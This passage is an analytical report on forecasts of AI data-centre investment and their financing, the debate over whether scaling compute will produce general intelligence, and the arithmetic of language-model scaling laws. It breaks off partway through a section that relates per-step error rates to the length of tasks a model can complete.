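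Wachter and Wachter cite a much larger forecast for the whole industry from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects "multiple trillions a year" by 2028 or 2029. How much computing that represents depends on what the money pays for. Spending $2 trillion on construction, at roughly $40 billion a gigawatt, would add about 50 gigawatts of data centres in a year. If $2 trillion were instead the yearly cost of data centres already in use, Epoch AI's estimates of $7 billion to $13 billion a gigawatt would imply a total of 150 to 290 gigawatts.

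### Forecasts for the whole industry

According to Telecompaper, TrendForce forecast in October that the nine American and Chinese companies it tracks would spend more than $1.5 trillion on capex of all kinds in 2027, at least 57% more than in 2026.

In its baseline, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI capital spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Its estimates for five years of spending range from $4 trillion to $8 trillion. For the baseline, the bank uses Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to estimate how many AI chips companies will install, then works out what data centres, power and other equipment those chips would need. It assumes that existing sites will provide 15% of the required space in 2026 and 30% in 2031, which reduces construction costs.

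This method shows what else companies would have to buy if analysts are right about Nvidia, and Goldman says it doesn't forecast demand for AI. Those analysts presumably base their forecasts partly on the hyperscalers' spending plans, so the result is weak evidence that the plans are sensible. The baseline also implies growth of only about 16% a year, so TrendForce's nine companies would nearly reach Goldman's 2031 level in 2027. The two forecasts differ in scope, but that probably doesn't explain a four-year gap.

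Forecasts of AI spending have quickly become outdated. *The AI Power Surge*, an older paper from the think tank CSIS, modelled three growth scenarios on earlier technologies. In the most aggressive, cumulative capital spending on generative AI reached $2.35 trillion by 2030. The five hyperscalers' total capex for 2025 and 2026 is already about $1.2 trillion on current guidance, and TrendForce's forecast for 2027 would take it past $2.35 trillion three years early, although spending on generative AI alone would reach that level later. A March 2026 column in the IMF's magazine put the capital needs of the world's data centres at $6.7 trillion by 2030.

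Another way to estimate the total is to multiply planned gigawatts by the cost per gigawatt. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* counts roughly 110 gigawatts in public plans and cites Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for a cost of $60 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt. That gives $6.6 trillion to $8.8 trillion, which, according to the article, would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to finance.

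### How Van Nieuwerburgh reaches $10.3 trillion

The most detailed of the large forecasts is also based on gigawatts. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a September 2026 draft for the Brookings Institution, estimated that AI data centres in the United States would require about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh is a finance professor at Columbia Business School.

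His starting point is a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models:

| Part of the campus | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Data-centre facility | 2.2 |
| Extra power infrastructure | 0.4 |
| Computing equipment | 5.6 |
| Total | 8.2 |

About a sixth of the electricity goes to cooling and other overhead. The rest can run roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at about $4 million a rack. Multiplying the cost of the whole campus by five gives $41 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion.

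He then estimates that companies would start operating 182.8 gigawatts by 2032 and another 117.2 gigawatts later, but would never complete 226.9 gigawatts, about 43% of the pipeline, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the United States currently has about 57 gigawatts installed.

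At $41 billion each, the 182.8 gigawatts would cost about $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion or so appears to be money spent by 2032 on projects that finish afterwards. This extra spending affects the comparison with an earlier draft, from March, in which Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied a possible 200 gigawatts by the same price and got $8.2 trillion. The forecast rose by $2.1 trillion in six months even though he now expects fewer gigawatts by 2032.

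The total depends heavily on the price per gigawatt. At Huang's $60 billion to $80 billion, the capacity finished by 2032 alone would cost $11 trillion to $14.6 trillion. Announced prices for single projects can be much lower. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana costs $11 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or $5 billion per gigawatt, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is less than half of what Van Nieuwerburgh allows for the facility and its power supply, so it probably excludes the cost of most of the half a million chips inside.

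The forecast also depends on spending continuing to rise. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five hyperscalers' capex at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026. If those figures are used for the first two years, spending over the remaining six years would have to average about $1.5 trillion a year. TrendForce expects spending of about that much in 2027, but its figure covers nine companies' spending worldwide.

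### Who would pay

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses generated. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital spending of the five largest will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Outside investors would therefore have to supply more of the money, through leases, joint ventures, loans to individual projects, private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) and bonds backed by data-centre rents.

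His March draft includes Morgan Stanley's breakdown of the roughly $2.9 trillion the hyperscalers would need for additional compute from 2025 to 2028. More than half would come from outside capital. About 60% of the total would be equity and 40% debt, including about $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate debt and $150 billion of structured finance. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) cited a similar Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also forecasts a shift from cash flow to debt.

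Hyperscalers tend to buy computing equipment with their own money, while outside lenders finance the sites and power supply, often covering 70% to 80% of the cost. Meta initially owned all of its Hyperion data centre, a project of about 2 gigawatts that costs around $30 billion, then sold 80% of the equity to outside investors. Its cost of about $15 billion per gigawatt is also close to the cost of buildings and power without chips in Van Nieuwerburgh's model.

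OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit ratings and couldn't easily borrow on this scale themselves. Lenders will finance a data centre for them if a hyperscaler with a good rating signs the lease, because they can then rely on the hyperscaler's credit. The labs rent the computers from the hyperscaler.

### Comparison with earlier building booms

Van Nieuwerburgh also compares the AI forecast with past American investment booms, measured as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's yearly output. These were his March figures:

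| Boom | Years | Average yearly investment, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
| AI data centres (forecast) | 2025–2032 | 2.8 |

The September draft raises the figure for AI to 3.63% and for telecoms to 1.10%, and lowers the figure for railways, now measured from 1870, to 2.24%. AI's lead over railways grew from about a sixth to more than three-fifths within six months, partly because the 19th-century estimate changed. AI still exceeds every other boom he considers, including the canals.

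The historical figures are not strictly comparable. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had assembled them on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI forecast includes chips, which are arguably comparable to rolling stock. Chips make up most of the computing equipment, which is about two-thirds of the cost. They also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than a railway line. Buildings and power infrastructure alone would come to roughly 1.2% of GDP a year, about the same as electrification and well below the railways.

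Most of the AI boom is also a forecast, unlike the past booms. The 3.63% includes six years of spending that companies could still reduce.

### Whether anyone has priced AGI

None of the forecasts with a published method starts from an estimate of what AGI would take. Goldman Sachs works from expected chip sales, Moerdler from signed contracts and Van Nieuwerburgh from planned capacity. OpenAI mentioned AGI when it launched Stargate, but the $500 billion was a budget for four years of construction, and OpenAI did not claim it would be enough to reach AGI. Hess reports that OpenAI raised its projection in July to give its models an edge while competition for compute was intense. That reason would justify further increases for as long as rivals kept spending, whether or not AGI was close.

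To estimate the cost of AGI, a forecaster would need to know how much compute it requires and what that compute will cost when someone buys it. The cost of compute depends on chip and electricity prices, and estimates such as $41 billion per gigawatt give at least a rough idea of it. The amount required is much harder to estimate. It also changes with algorithmic progress, which gives the same capability for less compute, so a sum that was too small in 2026 might be ample in 2030.

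Even a reliable estimate of the compute needed to train such a model couldn't be compared directly with the $10.3 trillion, because much of that money would pay for serving customers. The two leading labs' $1.3 trillion is a closer match, but it also includes inference.

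## Why do some people expect scaling to reach general intelligence, and why do others doubt it?

Estimating what AGI would cost requires a view on whether more compute would produce it at all. People who think so usually hold one of three views. Some think existing methods need only more compute and data ("scaling alone"). Others think scaling will work as long as researchers keep improving the methods ("scaling plus research"). Still others expect scaling to produce AI that can do AI research and then invent whatever is missing ("automated research").

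Sam Altman comes closest to arguing that scaling alone is enough. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that it appears one can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He didn't claim that the methods of 2025 would be enough without further changes. The purest version of the view is the slogan "scale is all you need", which Marcus says in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* became popular enough to appear on T-shirts.

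Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed case for scaling plus research in 2024, in the "From GPT-4 to AGI" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He measured progress from compute and better algorithms in tenfold gains. He also included gains from "unhobbling", or changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He expected compute and algorithms together to yield a gain of about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He thought that by then models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and that automated researchers would solve the remaining problems.

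Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, also expects automated research. In a January 2026 essay, which Kahn (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, he writes that adding compute and training tasks makes AI predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill Anthropic can measure. A commenter posted that passage on Hacker News. In another passage, which Lockwood quotes, Amodei says AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

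The best-known critics of scaling think AGI is possible. Marcus wants to build it by other means, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs a company that is trying to build it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to spend more money on larger data centres or on developing different ideas.

### What Sutton's lesson supports

Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and Sutton finds similar patterns in speech recognition and computer vision.

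Sutton was writing about search and learning in general, and language models are a doubtful example of what he wanted. He hoped for agents that "can discover like we can", but a language model first learns from what people have already written. According to Marcus, Sutton expressed serious concerns about the current approach in a keynote at the major AI conference NeurIPS in late 2025.

*The Bitter Lesson* is also weak support for spending a lot of money soon. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, but training compute has grown about five times as fast as Moore's law, the long-run improvement in ordinary chips, and Aschenbrenner attributes this mainly to investment. Someone who accepted the whole essay could still decide to wait for prices to fall.

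### The argument in steps

Proponents of scaling usually argue that a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute increases, and that lower error has so far brought new abilities. Since nobody has yet found a limit, they conclude that enough compute will produce AGI.

The claim about prediction error has the best support. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, and the error measures how badly it does. A scaling law is a fitted formula, often of roughly this form:

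error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the error that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and 100,000 times the compute removes about 44%. Aschenbrenner says the trend has held over more than 15 orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

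Altman's logarithm makes the cost of this easier to see. If intelligence rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in resources, then going from $1 billion to $10 billion buys one step for an extra $9 billion. The next step costs $90 billion and the one after that costs $900 billion. These are steeply diminishing returns, and Altman accepts them. His answer in *Three Observations* is that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. If value were merely exponential, it would follow

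intelligence = ln(resources), so value = e^(k × intelligence) = resources^k

and with k equal to 1, value would grow in proportion to spending. With anything steeper, a company could keep multiplying its budget and still come out ahead. The algebra is fine, but Altman gives no data on how value depends on intelligence, and his case for exponentially rising investment rests on it.

Altman also says that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and cites a drop of about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Aschenbrenner puts the drop between the same two models at sixfold for input and fourfold for output. Altman may have meant a smaller and much cheaper version of GPT-4o.

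### From prediction error to general ability

It is much less certain that lower error leads to general ability, though there is a reasonable case that it does. To predict text well, a model has to learn a good deal about what the text describes. The next line of a proof, for example, depends on the mathematics. As models got better at prediction, their abilities also clearly broadened. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023), which was trained with roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute, to a clever high-school student.

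But ability can also change a great deal while prediction error hardly changes. Aschenbrenner reports that the original GPT-4, before any further training, completed 5% of a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and more of this further training, along with better tools and supporting software, raised the figure to nearly 40%. All of these versions started from the same base model, so a scaling law for next-token prediction would have given the same result for each.

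Aschenbrenner's other main example has a similar problem. When researchers published MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%. Its creators thought larger budgets would be impractical if trends continued, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. About a year later a model reached 50%, and scores later passed 90%. Aschenbrenner presents this as a defeat for the sceptics, who were indeed wrong about the timing. However, the model that reached 50% answered each question 64 times and took a majority vote. He also estimates that step-by-step reasoning helps as much on such problems as increasing compute more than tenfold. The MATH result is therefore good evidence that scaling works when combined with research, but rather poor evidence that it works alone.

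Aschenbrenner replies that test scores follow smooth trends too, if they are plotted the right way. OpenAI showed such a trend for coding problems over a millionfold range of compute. Such a trend would be more impressive if someone chose the plot before seeing the results, and no one can tell from a smooth curve for coding when a model will be able to run a project or notice that its instructions make no sense.

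### Whether there is a ceiling

Amodei says AI's cognitive capabilities have shown a "smooth, unyielding increase" while public opinion has swung back and forth. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says this reinterprets scaling laws as people reinterpreted Moore's law so they could say it still held.

He has a point, because developers have changed what they scale. By 2024 they were running short of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public crawl of the internet contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can reuse text, but after about 16 passes, further passes bring almost no benefit. Aschenbrenner wrote that without something new, progress would level off despite the massive investments, but he guessed that the labs would find a solution.

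Developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Sutskever said in November 2025 that, from what he had read, they were now using more compute for this than for predicting text. Patel, who interviewed him in *Ilya Sutskever*, said he knew of no relationship for reinforcement learning as clean as the old scaling laws for text prediction. A supporter of scaling can fairly say that customers care about ability, whichever kind of training produces it, but the long record for prediction error is then only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

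Even an unbroken trend wouldn't prove that scaling will yield general intelligence. Altman's formula is logarithmic and has no upper limit, so it implies that enough money would buy any level of intelligence. The formula for prediction error has a floor, and nobody knows whether a model near that floor would be generally intelligent. Under either formula, the money required could be more than anyone can pay.

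### Marcus on reliability

Marcus has argued since 2022 that large language models will never be reliable enough. He thinks more data won't fix their hallucinations (confident false statements) or their trouble with reasoning, unusual cases and generalising to situations unlike those in their training data. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

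The usual reply to Marcus is that he has been wrong before. Aschenbrenner says that GPT-3 overcame the barriers Marcus predicted after GPT-2, and that GPT-4 overcame those he predicted after GPT-3. Aschenbrenner is an opponent of Marcus, and his summary doesn't list the predictions. Later models do, however, reason far better than most sceptics expected, and some reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

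Reliability has improved too, but from a low base. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For 80% success, the best figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anyone who predicted that reliability would stop improving was wrong. Still, a worker who failed one task in five would need a lot of supervision, and "reliable enough" has no numerical threshold, so Marcus can maintain his position through many more improvements.

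In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a report for the AAAI's 2026 conference, Belle and Marcus again argue against "scaling is all you need", citing persistent difficulties with reliable symbolic reasoning. But in late 2025 Marcus allowed that pure scaling might "somehow magically" still succeed.

Both sides could also claim the same success. When a language model writes and runs a program, or sends a proof to a checker, it relies on explicit symbols and rules. Marcus could call that neurosymbolic, while Aschenbrenner counts giving models tools as unhobbling.

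### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever's doubts carry extra weight because he helped start the age of scaling. He told Patel that it had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but didn't believe it would transform everything, and he expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out".

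Sutskever's main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also design training tasks with the public tests in mind. That would help explain why a model can do well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

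One possible explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but thinks it explains mathematics and programming poorly, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, which researchers could discover.

Aschenbrenner had already offered a partial answer in 2024. He wrote that a language model in training skims a textbook once, while a student stops, argues with friends and tries the exercises. He suggested that models might learn from less data if they could study like that. He also noted that models can already learn quickly from material in their prompts. Given a dictionary and grammar materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into it about as well as a person with the same materials, but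 it couldn't retain the skill afterwards.

The Olympiad results also count against the simplest reading of the student comparison, because the problems were new and could not have been in any practice set. The results fit quite well with a more careful reading, in which training by trial and error should work best in subjects like mathematics, where answers can be clearly marked right or wrong. Feedback on managing people or choosing a research direction is much slower and vaguer.

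Patel raised a different difficulty, asking how a lab with fifty ideas but little compute would know which one would prove as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. No experiment in the original transformer paper needed more than 64 chips, but researchers became convinced of the design's importance only as it succeeded at larger and larger scales. Sutskever replied that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to find out. It had raised $3 billion, and he argued that much of his rivals' larger spending went on serving customers. He has an obvious interest in believing that ideas matter more than budgets, and Altman and Amodei have an interest in believing the opposite.

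He forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He didn't say when current methods would stall, so the progress of 2026 doesn't contradict him. He also expected companies whose methods had stalled to earn "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits.

### LeCun on the physical world

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that people learn a great deal from the physical world that models don't get from text. His example, which Sutskever repeated to Patel, is that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice. The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a related argument that models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, and that adding compute or data won't help because a shortage of either isn't the cause.

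At least one of LeCun's predictions was too strong. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't be able to reason about physical interactions with the real world, and Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 did so easily a year later. But answering a written question about a moving object is much easier than catching one, and LeCun's point about driving doesn't depend on that prediction.

Sutskever replies that the teenager isn't starting from nothing. He says that as a five-year-old who was excited about cars, he could probably already recognise them well enough to drive, and evolution may have supplied much of that ability. This explains why people find driving easy, but it doesn't make driving any easier for a machine.

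The objection is serious if AGI must be able to do physical work such as fitting a kitchen, but it matters much less if the definition covers only office work, as Aschenbrenner's does. He defines AGI as AI that could do any job a person can do remotely.

### Whether automated research could supply the rest

If AI could do AI research, it could work on fixing many of the weaknesses behind these objections. Aschenbrenner imagined millions of automated researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In his argument, automating AI research first matters more than making the first system good at everything, because a system that was bad at driving could still design a successor that was good at it.

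This reduces what scaling has to achieve, but scaling still has to achieve it. Sutskever complains that the industry has more companies than ideas. If models are best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, they might greatly speed up coding and experiments while still leaving people to decide which experiments are worth running.

Automated researchers would also need chips to run experiments. Around nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on things other than final training runs, including many experiments. If a million extra researchers shared the same data centres, each would have much less compute for testing ideas. They might ease the shortage by choosing better experiments or using less compute for each one, but it is still a good reason to doubt that progress would speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

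### What surveys of experts have found

Critics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Of the 475 people surveyed, 67% were in academia and 19% in companies. About 20% were students. The survey accompanied a report that 24 researchers worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The report listed weaknesses such as poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning.

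The question covered all current approaches, including those outside language models, which makes the result more striking. But it was mainly about scaling alone, so a researcher who expected AGI within ten years through scaling and two or three new ideas could honestly have answered "unlikely". The answers are also old for this field.

AI researchers have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 survey, they expected that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In a survey a year later they said 2025, though models could arguably do it already. Their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys.

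The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments). In the first results, published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median forecast gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven mathematics problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

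Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked panellists how likely it was that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert said 80%. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

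The headline year of 2050 therefore leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date in the late 2050s. (Medians don't combine exactly, so this is only approximate.)

These dates are much later than Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's, partly because the Institute's definition is so demanding. The panel may still be too cautious. Its experts predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos had nearly reached that before the survey closed. The published results don't show how many panellists think scaling would be enough to produce AGI.

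### Replacing "eventually" with a date and a budget

Sutton wrote that breakthroughs "eventually" come from scaling computation, which is a reasonable description of the past 70 years. But the word makes his claim almost impossible to refute as a forecast, because supporters can respond to any disappointment by saying that the models need more compute. The forum post similarly objects that, barring catastrophe, everything gets solved eventually. People can also stretch the term "AGI" to fit whatever the latest model can do.

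The people in this debate differ a lot in how much they have committed themselves to.

| Source | What should arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2025 | Human-level work on complex problems in many fields | No date for AGI |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job | Plausibly by 2027 |
| Amodei, 2026 | "Powerful AI", beyond any Nobel Prize winner | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, perhaps much later |
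| Sutskever, 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| Median expert, 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

The entry for Amodei comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but could also be considerably further out. Because he allows for a longer timeline, he won't have been proven wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by 2028.

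Aschenbrenner made his forecast easier to prove wrong by attaching costs to his dates. He thought a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars was very likely by the end of 2027, and one costing more than $100 billion was plausible. A forecast can also be made testable by defining success by what a company would do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model for forecasting the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require.

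One testable version of the scaling claim might be that by the end of 2030, after OpenAI and Anthropic have spent the roughly $1.3 trillion they have projected or promised between them, some company will be selling a system that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Its developers will have trained a large neural network to predict text and then trained it further on tasks by reinforcement learning. People who believe in scaling plus research would drop the condition about methods. The Automated Coder would be a better first test for automated research, although writing code is only part of research.

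The Institute's median expert would presumably give this claim well under a 20% chance, since the median forecast for AGI by any method by 2039 is roughly 20%. If the claim failed, a supporter could propose $10 trillion and 2040 instead, but Aschenbrenner gives a reason why that extension would be harder to believe. He expects compute and algorithms to improve unusually fast this decade because budgets are rising from millions of dollars towards a trillion, chips are being specialised for AI, and researchers are finding the easier improvements. Budgets can't keep multiplying once a single cluster costs a trillion dollars. He says AGI "might be a long way out" if the present build-up doesn't produce it within five to ten years of his writing.

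## What does each further increase in compute buy?

Any budget for AGI depends on how much a model improves each time its developer multiplies the compute. Researchers have measured this most carefully for prediction error, which they call loss. They show the model text it has never seen, note the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

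### The formula for loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that remains however much compute is used. A and B set how much loss comes from too small a model and too little data, and the exponents a and b set how fast those two parts shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly C = 6 × N × D. With fixed compute, a developer who trains a larger model has to train it on less data.

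The constants in the original paper were somewhat inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20.

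Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, the model that gave the law its nickname, on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.4 trillion tokens for its 70 billion parameters. The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times the compute, with the increase split evenly between parameters and data.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
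| Floor (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| From limited model size (A/N^a) | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| From limited data (B/D^b) | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Total (L) | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The total falls by less than 3%, but the part above the floor falls by about a third. Only that part can shrink, so its fall better measures what the extra compute achieved.

### A $500 trillion training run

An older, simpler formula makes the returns to compute look much worse. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and found that loss fell in proportion to compute^(−0.05). The formula they fitted has no minimum loss above zero. Under it, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

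OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost around $500 million. If efficiency never improved, a run with a million times the compute would cost about $500 trillion, more than four times annual world economic output. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) concludes that scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable scaling.

If the floor is 1.82, no amount of money could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that performance would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

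Halving the loss above the floor, however, takes far less than a million times the compute. The corrected constants imply that this loss shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.18), so halving it takes about 50 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly 90 times because it uses the original exponents. Forethought estimates that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute, so each would have roughly halved the loss above the floor.

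The exponents 0.05 and 0.18 mostly describe the same data in different ways. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and reports that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also trace part of the difference between the exponents to the 2020 paper's smaller models and its way of counting parameters.

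It is less clear how far these curves can be extended. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula, although it fits its own data well, predicts less accurately as the jump in compute grows. A million-fold extrapolation goes a hundred times further than the one for GPT-4, so the $500 trillion figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate.

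### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

The $500 trillion figure also depends on a dollar always buying the same amount of useful compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The 2.8 figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that better methods double effective compute about every eight months.

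Together these gains multiply the effective compute that a fixed budget buys by about 3.9 each year. At that rate, a $500 million run in about ten years would have a million times the effective compute of a $500 million run today. If a developer also raised its spending 3.6-fold a year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, it would reach that level in a little over five years, but the last run would cost about $400 billion. The extra spending therefore saves about five years, though scaling laws can't show whether that is commercially worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

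Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that scaling will stall unless efficiency keeps doubling. Lu distinguishes "logical compute", the work a plain version of the model would require, from the energy and hardware a lab uses to do that work. Scaling laws describe the benefit of logical compute, while engineers can keep reducing the energy and hardware it requires through better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and models that activate only some of their parameters at a time.

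Lu's paper has no new experiments, but it does have a formula for a lab with a constant yearly budget of energy and hardware. If efficiency doubles β times a year, the loss above the floor after t years, as a share of its starting level, is

(1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2))^(−κ)

where κ is the compute exponent. Lu sets κ at 0.063, which is close to the exponents that researchers get without a floor, although the formula concerns the loss above one. The table shows the fall after ten years with Lu's exponent and with the 0.18 from the corrected Chinchilla constants.

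| Efficiency doublings per year | Fall in ten years, κ = 0.063 | Fall in ten years, κ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 35% |
| 0.5 (Moore's law) | 25% | 55% |
| 0.75 (image-recognition algorithms, 2012–2019) | 31% | 65% |

The choice of exponent matters more here than the rate of doubling. Lu's claim that efficiency doublings are "required" also depends on a constant budget. A company can do without them while it can keep multiplying its spending, which may not be long. The weaker claim, that scaling would soon become unaffordable without efficiency gains, seems right.

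Forethought objects that algorithmic progress doesn't change the multiple of compute that each further improvement requires. If the compute needed falls threefold in a year, the same multiple applies to a lower base. But according to Fogelson and colleagues' summary of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much algorithmic progress depends on scale and changes the exponent itself, so the methods help large training runs more than small ones. If so, returns to compute have diminished less steeply than a fixed exponent implies, and labs with small budgets benefit less from new methods than the usual averages suggest.

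### From small errors to long tasks

Customers don't buy lower loss, and a small reduction in errors can make a large practical difference. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model fails each step with probability e. It completes n steps without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this to one half gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

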